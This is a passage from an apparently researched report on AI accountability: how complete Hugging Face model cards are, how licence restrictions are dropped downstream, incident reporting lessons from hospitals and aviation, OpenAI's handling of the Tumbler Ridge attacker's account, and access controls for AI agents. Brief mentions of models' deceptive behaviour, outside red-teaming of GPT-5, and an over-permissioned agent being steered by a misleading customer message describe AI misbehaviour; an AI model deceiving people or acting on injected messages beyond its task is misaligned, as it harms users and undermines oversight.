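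Chae and colleagues also searched the cards for keywords from a list of risks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Information security came up for 288 models, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256, and harmful bias for 183. But a card can contain a keyword without giving deployers information they can use. A general warning that a model may produce harmful content could count, even with no detail on which requests cause the harm or how often. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections frequently relied on such warnings and left out the tests, the failures observed and the conditions under which safety got worse. The 75.2% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of cards with useful safety information.

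Studies that graded the cards' content had less favourable results. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, rated each topic in 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, but rarely in depth. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found through manual inspection that 91% of models lacked complete information about their uses. *Learning From the Best* (2026) sampled 18 popular cards and found that 12 had explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse.

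Sometimes the information exists but is missing from the card. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the cards and licences do not mention it, so Chae and colleagues left it out of their count. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. Linking to the policy in each Qwen card would have raised the share of models with a visible policy from 21.2% to about 40%.

In this sample of popular models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance keywords a card contained. Liang and colleagues found in 2022 that 39% of the 100 most downloaded models' cards had a section on limitations, compared with 17.4% of all cards. The two results are compatible because Liang and colleagues compared the most popular models with everything on the site, including experiments that almost nobody used, while Chae and colleagues compared popular models with one another.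 Among those popular models, the developer mattered more than the number of downloads. Cards from Meta and Google contained many more safety keywords than cards for Qwen models, which suggests that company habits determine the contents more than user demand does.

### How many models have no card

Two large studies disagree about how many models lack a card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports cards for 67% of 1.86 million models, which leaves about a third without one. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share without a card at over 60% in two parts of the paper and over 50% in another.

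Neither study explains the difference, but it probably comes from the age of the data and what counts as a card. Laufer and colleagues requested the card of every model from Hugging Face's servers and accepted any text, even a card of 11 characters. Horwitz and colleagues cite earlier papers for their figure of over 60%, and Hugging Face was adding more than 100,000 models a month, so an older share could soon be out of date. Older counts did find cards for a smaller share of models. In October 2022, Liang and colleagues found them for only 32,111 of 74,970 models, or about 43%.

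In a separate count, *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) reports that just over 31% of models lacked a card in March 2025. The lower estimate of a third is therefore the better one, if any text at all counts as a card. The share of models without a useful card must be much higher, since only 279 of the 5,027 software engineering models in the same catalogue (5.55%) reported any evaluation results in May 2026.

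Counting models also exaggerates the importance of the missing cards, because the 43% of models that had cards in 2022 received 90.5% of all downloads. A deployer who picks a well-known model today will almost certainly find a card, but it may contain nothing about the deployer's own situation.

### Why cards are thin

The usual explanation is that developers know what a card should contain but lack the time or incentive to write it. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, found support for this in a survey of 50 producers, who publish models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who build those models into software on GitHub. Only 22% of the producers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models. Nearly two-thirds said time pressure always or often prevented complete documentation, about four in ten blamed the technical complexity of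 recording every detail, and only about one in ten blamed secrecy about the base model.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who had documented generative models on open platforms. Their paper, *Navigating Uncertainties*, reports that many did not know what they could measure, how to measure it, or whose job it was. One developer of a story-writing model had found no good benchmark for storytelling and judged new versions by comparing their output on the same prompt. Another could say exactly what a model they had once built to detect empathy in text was for, but found it impossible to define the proper uses of a general language model. A third left bias out of the card because the training data was public, and assumed that somebody else was probably checking it.

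If these developers are right, more time and better incentives would not be enough. Under the test for separating organisational from technical causes, a gap in a model card is organisational if the developer could have filled it with enough time, expertise and authority. The gap in the storytelling model's card is largely technical, because somebody would first have to invent a valid measure of good stories.

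Organisations could help close many of the other gaps in model cards. One developer considered toxicity and bias "way too hard" to document because they vary between cultures, but Tang and colleagues point to research that has measured them across cultures. That developer lacked expertise that an employer or a platform could supply. Another, at a start-up, thought it technically possible to measure bias and false statements but said the company was putting efficiency first. At a third organisation, an ethics team approached the developers, tried to get the model to produce offensive output, and helped write the section on bias and limitations. A university group without such a team could offer only a general warning that models of this type produce false information.

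Uncertainty about who should document a risk is also an organisational problem, although no single firm can resolve it. A company that adapts a model may assume that the original developer tested it for bias, while the developer expects each user to test it in its final setting. The mismatches that left AI images unlabelled in March 2026 had a similar cause.

The interviews therefore show that the organisational explanation is incomplete, though not wrong. Developers lack more than time, and even the best-staffed team would leave some blanks in a card. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each cause is, and Tang and colleagues recruited only in the United States and the European Union.

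Some developers also have reasons to leave a card incomplete. One told Tang and colleagues that a detailed account of the training data could reveal copyright violations, and another asked why anyone would want to advertise a model's weaknesses. Two interviewees had carefully documented bias and limitations but received no useful response to those sections. Rasmussen's account of drift under pressure suggests that developers in this position will gradually stop writing them.

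Automation can fill in some of the missing sections. In 2022, only 2% of cards had a section on environmental impact, and training software had generated about 85% of those sections. Software can record energy use or training settings because it already has the data, but it has no data on which uses the developer considered unsafe. Automation is therefore least helpful for the sections that a deployer most needs as a warning.

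### What fine-tuned copies lose

Most developers start with an existing model. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data for a narrower task, or they compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Others then adapt the result. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, one IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over several generations.

Laufer and colleagues compared the cards of parent models with those of their direct descendants. The parent's card was roughly twice as long on average, a difference of about 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Copying a model removes much of the card's content but rarely the whole card, since nearly every model in a family had some kind of card.

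A short card may be adequate if it refers readers to a fuller one. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes in passing that the cards of derivative models often extend the base model's card. But a reader can follow the reference only if it exists and still works. Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of models list their parent model. Of the 33,870 parent models they identified, 1,612 were no longer on the site. Removing one version of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, broke 3,038 references. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, fewer than a third of each group said they had traced a model beyond its immediate parent. Both groups complained that information was scattered across several sites and that some base models were undocumented.

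Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, so copying the parent's card in full would not solve the problem. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than their parents to produce toxic text. Even accurate test results for the parent would then mislead a deployer who relied on them. Whoever adapts a model has to carry the old warnings forward and also repeat the tests, and repeating the tests takes far more work.

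### What happens to licence restrictions

Licences offer the best measure of how well a model's restrictions carry over when others reuse it, because researchers can compare licences automatically across thousands of projects. A model's card usually names its licence. Some licences written for AI models prohibit particular uses, such as surveillance, and require anyone who passes the model on to include the same terms. These prohibitions are the legal counterpart of the card's warnings against unsuitable uses.

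Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed these terms from popular models into applications. They searched GitHub for code that mentioned any of 9,112 models, checked that the code ran the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment, and identified the licences in each project. They sorted the licences into categories and checked each pair against a table of compatible and incompatible terms. Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) had conflicting licences. In about 85% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one, which allows almost any use.

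The 35.5% figure depends heavily on that table, which Jewitt and colleagues made by extending an existing table for ordinary software to cover AI licences. Two other tables gave conflict rates of only 1.1% and 3.2%. The higher figure is more informative about safety, because conventional tables were not designed to recognise limits on how people may use a model. It is less reliable as a count of legal violations. For example, an application might download the model from Hugging Face each time it runs and never redistribute it, and lawyers could then disagree about what the application's licence has to include. Either way, a person who finds the application sees a licence that permits nearly everything and may never learn that the model's developer prohibited surveillance.

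A later study by the same group, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern after tracing 232,270 chains from training data through a model to an application. Among chains with a known licence at every stage, AI-specific licences were kept in only 4.2% of the moves from model to application. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence dropped its terms. The study covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and these may be better or worse documented than the rest.

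Much of this loss appears to be organisational. "Copyleft" licences, which require derived software to stay open on the same terms, survived 39% of the same moves. Software developers have had tools for decades that warn them when a component carries a copyleft licence, but no comparable tool checks AI licences along the whole chain. Some of the difference may be coincidence, because many developers choose copyleft for their own reasons. Still, a prototype checker tested in the 2025 study could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, so in those cases the developer could have complied by choosing another licence, without changing the model.

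Developers who fine-tune a model sometimes loosen its licence before the model reaches an application. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent model, usually a less restrictive one. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, yet the most frequent replacements were Apache 2.0 and MIT, which have no such condition.

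Some restrictions are weak from the start. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and sets limits on their use in the separate policy that the cards omit. Chae and colleagues argue that the Apache licence grants rights so broad that they leave no room for those limits and often override them. A developer who copied the licence faithfully would therefore pass on the permission without the restriction. The remedy is to redraft the licence, because better record-keeping by the people who copy the model would not fix this.

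### Whether deployers read cards and act on them

The survey by Ajibode and colleagues suggests that some people do read model cards, since 37.5% of the consumers surveyed considered documentation critical when choosing a model. Only the model's size ranked higher, at 40.3%, while benchmark results reached 26.4% and download figures 13.9%. Nearly a third of consumers also named incomplete or unclear documentation among their three main worries about reusing a model.

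When the information they need is missing, consumers said they search the model's code repository and related papers, ask other users, and run small tests. If doubts remain, some switch to a better-documented model, and one reported using the doubtful model only for experiments, not in production. These answers suggest that documentation can change consumers' decisions, and that gaps in it shift work from one producer to many consumers.

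The survey is weak evidence about warnings in particular. Only about 5% of invited consumers responded, and people who care about documentation may have been more likely to respond. The answers are self-reported, and most came from application developers or people who integrate models into software. A hospital manager or a recruiter buying a finished product may behave quite differently. "Documentation" also includes installation instructions and sample code, which a developer needs to run the model.

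The developers Tang and colleagues interviewed thought their users had little interest in the rest. One said users often skipped the documentation and asked for quick advice on Discord, a chat service. Another, who had worked on the ethical sections of a card, said people approved of them but "don't find it necessary". Both sets of evidence may be accurate, since developers may read a card carefully to learn whether a model will work for them but skip the part about whom it might harm.

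Even a willing reader may have trouble finding the warnings. In the 100 cards that Mamirov and colleagues examined, information about use appeared under 97 headings. Ajibode and colleagues asked producers and consumers where 20 kinds of information belonged, and the two groups differed significantly on 16. Two-thirds of producers put training settings in the README, a project's introductory text file, while 42% of consumers expected a separate configuration file. Some of the disagreement may be about names, since the README file on Hugging Face is the model card. For example, many producers put test results in the README, and many consumers look for them in the model card.

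Direct evidence that cards change deployers' decisions is thin. The closest approach is an experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and ran to nearly 600 words on average. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They estimated the effect as

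effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where T is average weekly downloads for the models with new cards, C is the same for the comparison models, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. Both are measured relative to each model's earlier downloads, so that a few very popular models do not dominate the result. Subtracting the change in the comparison group removes any general rise or fall in traffic.

Downloads of the models with new cards rose moderately. This shows that somebody noticed the cards or that the site's search favoured them, but not that anyone used a model more safely. A safeguard should sometimes reduce downloads. If a card warned that a model misjudged messages in Spanish, a hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients ought to download a different model. A better experiment would give deployers the same model with and without its list of limitations and record which uses they approved.

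The format of model cards may discourage some of the people who most need the information. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) describes a trial in which 20 analysts from various industries, none of them machine-learning experts, used a card that let them explore the model's behaviour. The interaction helped them understand what the model meant for their work. The researchers argue that without careful design of this kind, many people who use models in their jobs cannot understand a card. The trial was small and measured understanding, so it does not show that the analysts would have made different decisions.

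### System cards and the law

The largest AI companies publish much fuller documents than most developers on Hugging Face do. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents from five of them in late 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 document covered safety tests most extensively, including attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 document described the whole system in the most detail, while Meta's Llama 4 document focused more on topics such as environmental impact and fine-tuning. The documents differ in scope and structure, which makes it difficult for a deployer to compare two products on the same risk.

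Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models from large and small providers on how completely public documents covered a list of topics. Software searched the web for each topic, and three language models classified the coverage as detailed, superficial or absent by vote. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest gap was on deceptive behaviour by models, where the 50 models together lost 148 of 200 possible points (four per model). They lost 124 of 200 on false or invented statements and 116 of 200 on child safety.

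These scores measure how much companies disclose, not whether the information is accurate. They also count material in blog posts, technical reports and code repositories, so a company can score well even if a deployer would have to gather the relevant facts from several places. Mamirov and colleagues describe many system cards as too general to act on.

The law now requires some of this disclosure, but mainly for the largest models. According to Chae and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both require developers to disclose safety risks. The European rules apply primarily to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Californian rules to those above 10²⁶. As with other disclosure rules, their effect depends on someone using the information. Because of the thresholds, they also apply to companies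 that already publish relatively detailed documents, and probably miss most of the small and fine-tuned models with the least detailed cards.

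## Incident reports and whether anyone acts on them

An incident report records something that went wrong after a model's release, whereas a model card warns of risks the developer knew about beforehand. The report goes to a person or organisation expected to act on it. It may describe a harm, such as a patient receiving the wrong drug, or a near miss, such as a nurse noticing the mistake just in time. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a paper on hospital reporting, gives the usual reason for collecting near misses, which is that many of them tend to precede a serious accident and have the same causes as the accident.

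Airlines and hospitals both adopted incident reporting, with very different results. Hospitals around the world have collected millions of reports, but there is little evidence that the reports have made care safer. AI incident reporting could have either result, depending on what happens after a report arrives.

### The steps between a report and a repair

Suppose a hospital keeps two drugs in nearly identical boxes, and a nurse picks up the wrong one but notices before giving the injection. To prevent the next mistake, the nurse has to recognise that the event is worth reporting and report it. Someone then has to pick that report out from the rest, find out why the mix-up happened, and get the boxes changed or stored apart. Finally, someone should tell the nurse what the hospital did.

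What staff notice depends partly on what the organisation asks them to report. Many health systems have asked for any unintended event that could have led to harm, a definition so broad that it gives little guidance. People also stop noticing problems that occur every day, so a decline in reports about look-alike boxes may mean that the hospital has fixed the problem or that nurses have got used to it. For this reason *Incident reporting and patient safety*, an editorial in a medical journal, calls hospitals' monthly incident counts "largely uninformative", except as a sign of how willing staff are to report.

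Filing a report takes time and can expose the reporter to blame. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* cites an estimate that 50% to 96% of incidents in American healthcare go unreported. Doctors file especially few reports because they are short of time, fear legal consequences, are unsure what to report or heard nothing after earlier reports. Nurses therefore write most reports, which often cover falls but rarely wrong diagnoses.

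Although many incidents go unreported, the reports that do arrive can overwhelm the people who sort them. By the mid-2010s the United Kingdom's national patient safety reporting system was receiving about 1.5 million reports a year. About a fifth of these were falls, although investigators learn nothing new from most falls. The system had the money and staff to pursue only a few kinds of problem each year, and took a long time to turn a report into a warning to other hospitals.

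Incident reporting is expensive even when it achieves little. A contributor to the medical blog KevinMD (2009) estimated that American hospitals spent 40 million hours a year on 30 million reports, or 80 minutes each, including the time to write, read, analyse and act on them. At the contributor's own hospital the cost was $1.6 million a year, equivalent to about 13 full-time employees at the assumed $60 an hour. The figures are old and rough, but they suggest that hospitals were spreading a lot of labour too thinly, since 80 minutes is more than a routine fall needs and far too little to investigate a serious error.

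A report is one person's early account and is often incomplete or wrong, so someone has to investigate it. The nurse can say that the boxes look alike, but probably doesn't know why the pharmacy bought them or who decided where to store them. An investigator needs time, training and access to other departments to find out. Somebody with authority over purchasing or storage then has to make the change. If staff keep reporting the same problem, their reporting is working but the hospital is failing to act on it.

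People who report incidents and never hear back tend to conclude that nothing happens, and they stop reporting. Poor follow-up therefore reduces reporting too. Multiplying separate probabilities for each step, from reporting to action, would miss this effect. The SAFE Loop paper describes early tests of a hospital programme built around giving reporters feedback.

### Why hospitals could not copy aviation's results

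American hospitals adopted incident reporting after the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, published *To Err Is Human* in 1999. According to *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, the idea came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In aviation, a mechanic who finds a faulty wire in one aircraft can lead to checks of every aircraft of that type. Reformers hoped that a report from one hospital would protect patients elsewhere in the same way.

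Aviation had decades of experience investigating accidents before airlines built their reporting systems. An airline's reports typically go to a safety team that is independent of line managers and answers to the board. The team decides what to investigate, and managers have to account for the improvements that follow. Hospitals built online forms, databases and classification schemes, but hired few trained investigators. People involved in the American reforms later acknowledged that they had given little thought to how hospitals would analyse the reports or handle so many of them.

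Collecting incident reports was not enough to make flying safe either. In 1989 British Airways had 47 four-drawer filing cabinets full of past investigations, most of which were only of historical interest. Charles Billings, who helped to create the American aviation reporting system, complained that too many people thought reporting was "the core and primary component of what was needed". In both industries a report is useful mainly because it starts an inquiry.

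Legal protections also help witnesses speak freely to aviation investigators. The Health Foundation's *Reporting and investigations* explains that the United Kingdom's Air Accident Investigation Branch is an independent body that publishes its reports in full without naming the people involved. Courts cannot use its interviews, notes or reports as evidence, and police who investigate the same accident have to gather their own. Hospital staff, by contrast, have often had to report incidents to the manager who could discipline them.

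Aviation also seems to capture a much larger share of some events than hospitals do. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The comparison is a little unfair, because a bird strike is harder to miss than a wrong diagnosis and less embarrassing to admit. The FAA has also made reporting easier, with at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers.

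Incident reporting is only one of many reasons flying became safer, and some researchers think its supporters have exaggerated how much it helped. Hospitals therefore provide better evidence of how reporting fails than aviation does of how much it can achieve.

### Where people record AI incidents

The best-known public collection of AI failures is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began work on in 2018. It accepts public submissions, and its editors decide which to include. Other projects work similarly, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches news coverage for incidents. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) describes companies repeating one another's mistakes because they had no shared record of what had gone wrong.

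These databases depend on what outsiders can discover. Wei and Heim note that the databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident and have little support from industry or government. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. Its editors can record that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but they cannot make the developer hand over the logs or explain why it happened. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries that Wei and Heim examined had reporting systems beyond independent databases.

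Companies are in a better position to investigate because they have the logs and the engineers. Many already collect user complaints, bug reports and descriptions of model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". They rarely share this material, and McGregor blames liability law. A frank written account of how a product hurt someone helps engineers fix the product, but it also helps that person's lawyers build a case against the company. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending.

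McGregor advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in ways that do not increase liability. This could improve one company's product, but other companies would not learn from it. British air accident law instead keeps investigators' material out of court while they publish their findings. Applying that protection to AI would encourage candour but deprive injured people of some evidence, so legislators would have to ensure claimants could still get the underlying facts in other ways.

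Reporting laws can require companies to disclose incidents to outsiders. When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates that covered general-purpose AI. In China, providers must give users a way to report problems and must themselves report illegal content to the government. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act provides for companies to report "serious incidents" to national regulators. California has since adopted a reporting duty in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

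According to McGregor, the European and Californian reporting duties apply only to the most serious or safety-critical cases. That limit should spare regulators the trivial reports that overwhelmed hospital systems, but it leaves out most near misses, which let people learn with the least harm. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute incident data at scale did not yet exist. Without it, a company could report on time to a regulator that has nobody to investigate, much as hospital staff filed reports that nobody had time to pursue.

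A bill introduced in the US Congress that month, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "hazard", "failure" and "security incident", and set out a path to federal reporting. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because they have well-established systems for sharing software vulnerabilities and companies are less likely to resist. The drawback is that reporting would not cover harm caused by a chatbot's advice, with no hacker involved, until a later stage.

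### Who should report, and to whom

Wei and Heim set out seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn from incidents, or hold companies accountable for harm |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies, outside organisations or governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| Stage of the danger | A hazard, a situation that exposes people to it, a near miss or actual harm |
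| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| Action after the report | Share information, publish it, audit the company or take regulatory action |

The purpose of a reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. A system meant for learning needs people to admit mistakes, which they do more readily if reporting is voluntary and the recipient cannot punish them. Accountability requires a recipient that can impose penalties, and companies have little reason to volunteer evidence against themselves. Few systems serve both purposes, so Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems, such as a voluntary scheme for sharing safety information and a channel through which citizens can prompt an audit.

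A single type of reporter is unlikely to know enough about an incident. In American agriculture, reports of pesticide poisoning come from sources including farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, because the harm can appear far from the person who used the product. Information about AI incidents can be just as scattered. If a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants, the developer may have the test results, the employer has the decisions, and the applicants know only that they were rejected.

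CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining three channels for reporting AI incidents. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have their own accessible system. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It therefore also recommends a standard way to classify reports and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

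The agency is the most important part of this proposal. The three channels would bring in more reports, but hospitals failed even though they had more reports than they could use. They lacked investigation boards like those in transport, which find root causes and recommend changes. Classification deserves some caution, because healthcare put much effort into defining and categorising incidents in the hope that the categories themselves would yield useful lessons. A short form that helps an investigator choose cases is probably better than a detailed one that discourages people from filing.

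### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

Police say that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured. Later that month Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

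The early steps in OpenAI's process worked. After a user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, an automated system flagged her account and passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some recommended contacting Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026), which credits The Wall Street Journal with first reporting the debate. Company leaders decided against it. According to The Decoder, a spokesperson said the activity had not met the threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

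Who made that decision is in dispute. In September 2026, people present at the shooting filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that investigators found a credible threat and recommended a referral, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled the investigators (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that team had been involved or that public relations had played any part. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him. British Columbia sued the company later that month for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

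The software had already found the account, so a more accurate detector would not have changed the outcome in June 2025. The outcome depended on the rule for contacting police and on the people who applied it, so this part of the failure was organisational. If the leaders followed the rule as written, the case resembles the Challenger decisions, in which following internal rules did not prevent a disaster.

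OpenAI's next failure was at least partly technical. The attacker opened a second account after the ban, and a system meant to catch returning offenders missed it. OpenAI found the account only after police released her name. The ban therefore did little to restrict her use of ChatGPT, and because OpenAI had not referred her to the police, they lacked information that only OpenAI had.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Israel National News reported that local police already knew her, had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. Her conversations might have persuaded police to act again, or police might only have added them to her file. As with a hospital report, the outcome would have depended on what the recipient did with the referral.

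### What OpenAI changed

Two days after Canadian ministers questioned OpenAI in Ottawa, the company's vice president of global policy wrote to the minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary said that OpenAI had recently made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a conversation. O'Leary added that mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess difficult cases, and that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria.

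This judgement is made in hindsight, but the change addresses a real defect. Reviewers who see only a conversation can rarely establish that an attack is imminent. They may be unable to check whether the user owns a gun or has threatened anyone before, but the police may be able to find out quickly. If reviewers need strong evidence of imminence before anyone calls the police, they have to find evidence that the police are better placed to gather.

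The letter dated the new criteria only to the past several months. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when they took effect but got no answer. If OpenAI changed the rule before February, re-examining old cases under it might have led the company back to the account before the attack. The minister, Evan Solomon, later said that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases, but the company did not specifically confirm this to the technology publication BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

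O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. DW reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published the same month, describes the current process. Automated tools flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for a more detailed investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The post does not specify who makes the final decision when reviewers disagree, which is at issue in the lawsuits.

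### The argument for a high threshold

*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), a Canadian commentary, argues against making companies report more of what their users write to the police. People tell chatbots private things, and a duty to report suspicious conversations would encourage companies to monitor users more closely. The same reasoning could extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. If the threshold for reporting were too low, people who had planned nothing could face a police investigation "or worse".

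False alarms are a serious problem because very few users are planning an attack. The share of flagged users who really are planning one is

share = (r × d) ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the proportion of all users who are planning an attack, d is the proportion of those people whom the software flags, and f is the proportion of everyone else whom it flags by mistake.

Suppose that 10 out of 10 million users are planning an attack, and that software flags 90% of them and 0.1% of other users. It would flag 9 planners and about 10,000 people who pose no threat. Even if human reviewers dismissed 99% of the mistaken flags and kept all 9 correct ones, about 100 harmless people would still be referred to the police, making up more than nine in ten referrals. Extra reviewers could reduce the errors only if they had enough time for each case.

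This is a strong argument against sending every automated flag to the police. It is weaker for an account like the Tumbler Ridge attacker's, which had already reached a group of employees, some of whom had read the conversations and wanted to refer the case. Cases that get that far should be much rarer than flags and more likely to involve a real threat. A company could therefore set a high threshold for referring automated flags and a lower one for cases that trained reviewers recommend referring. Where to set the lower threshold depends on how often those recommendations are correct and how much harm a mistaken police visit does.

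OpenAI has published little that helps settle either question. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it gave no figures for earlier quarters and did not say how many led to arrests or charges. Without outcomes, a count of referrals has the same weakness as a hospital's monthly incident count, since it mostly reflects how willing the company is to refer people.

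One case that OpenAI cited as support shows how hard it can be to judge outcomes. Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life or jailed a man over words that looked worse out of context. The dates imply that he was arrested in June, before the quarter OpenAI was describing.

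Reports of child sexual abuse material go through a more established process. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the quarterly rate of violence referrals. According to an earlier OpenAI account, the centre reviews the reports and sends them to law enforcement. The numbers are not strictly comparable, since one user or image can produce several reports. Violence referrals also require a prediction about what someone will do, whereas a reviewer can often recognise illegal material from the file itself.

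Geist would rather have companies publish their referral standards and report each year how often they disclose information to the authorities. If the standards then seemed too strict, governments could set uniform ones. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that voluntary measures are inadequate because only people who profit from the safety systems examine them.

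The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, has argued that lawmakers should specify what companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour, whatever the user's age. Any such rule would have to respect users' rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional effects, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

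## Access permissions and safety settings that are wrong or switched off

Access controls refuse an action before a person or program can carry it out. The software is old and reliable, but it enforces whatever settings an organisation gives it, including wrong ones. Many AI safety features have a similar weakness, because they protect only the products in which someone has switched them on. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* names weak access controls among the cybersecurity problems that "have persisted for decades".

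### How access control works

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to answer customers' questions about deliveries. The agent has to read order records, so the shop's computer system first checks the agent's identity. Every person and program proves its identity with a password or a token, a secret string that software uses instead of a password. The system then looks up what that identity is allowed to do.

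Large organisations rarely set permissions separately for each identity. They define roles, such as "delivery support", attach permissions to each role, and assign people and programs to roles. Someone with several roles has the permissions of all of them. Permissions also pass from one thing to another by inheritance. A role that can edit a folder can usually edit every file in it, and a program that an employee starts often runs with all of that employee's permissions. In the notation of sets:

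G = R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₖ

E = G \ N

An identity gets permissions from each of its roles. Least privilege is the rule that it should have only the permissions its current task needs. If a delivery agent can also issue refunds, the refund permission is excess. It does no harm on an ordinary day, but it increases the damage that a mistake, a stolen password or a misleading message from a customer could do.

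Two other controls limit the damage. Developers try out changes in a test environment, a copy of the system with no real customers, and only a few identities can change the live system, known as production. The system can also block the riskiest actions, such as deleting a live database, until a second person agrees. Both controls depend on correct settings. A test environment that holds the password to the live database is not really separate, and an approval rule has no effect on identities exempt from it.

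### Why permissions grow

Staff notice missing permissions much sooner than excess ones. An engineer who lacks a permission gets an error message, cannot finish the work and complains the same day, but excess permissions produce no error. Managers therefore hear only about missing permissions, and the quickest way to end the complaints is to assign a broad role. Permissions also build up when people change jobs, because they need the new role to start work, but keeping the old one holds nobody up.

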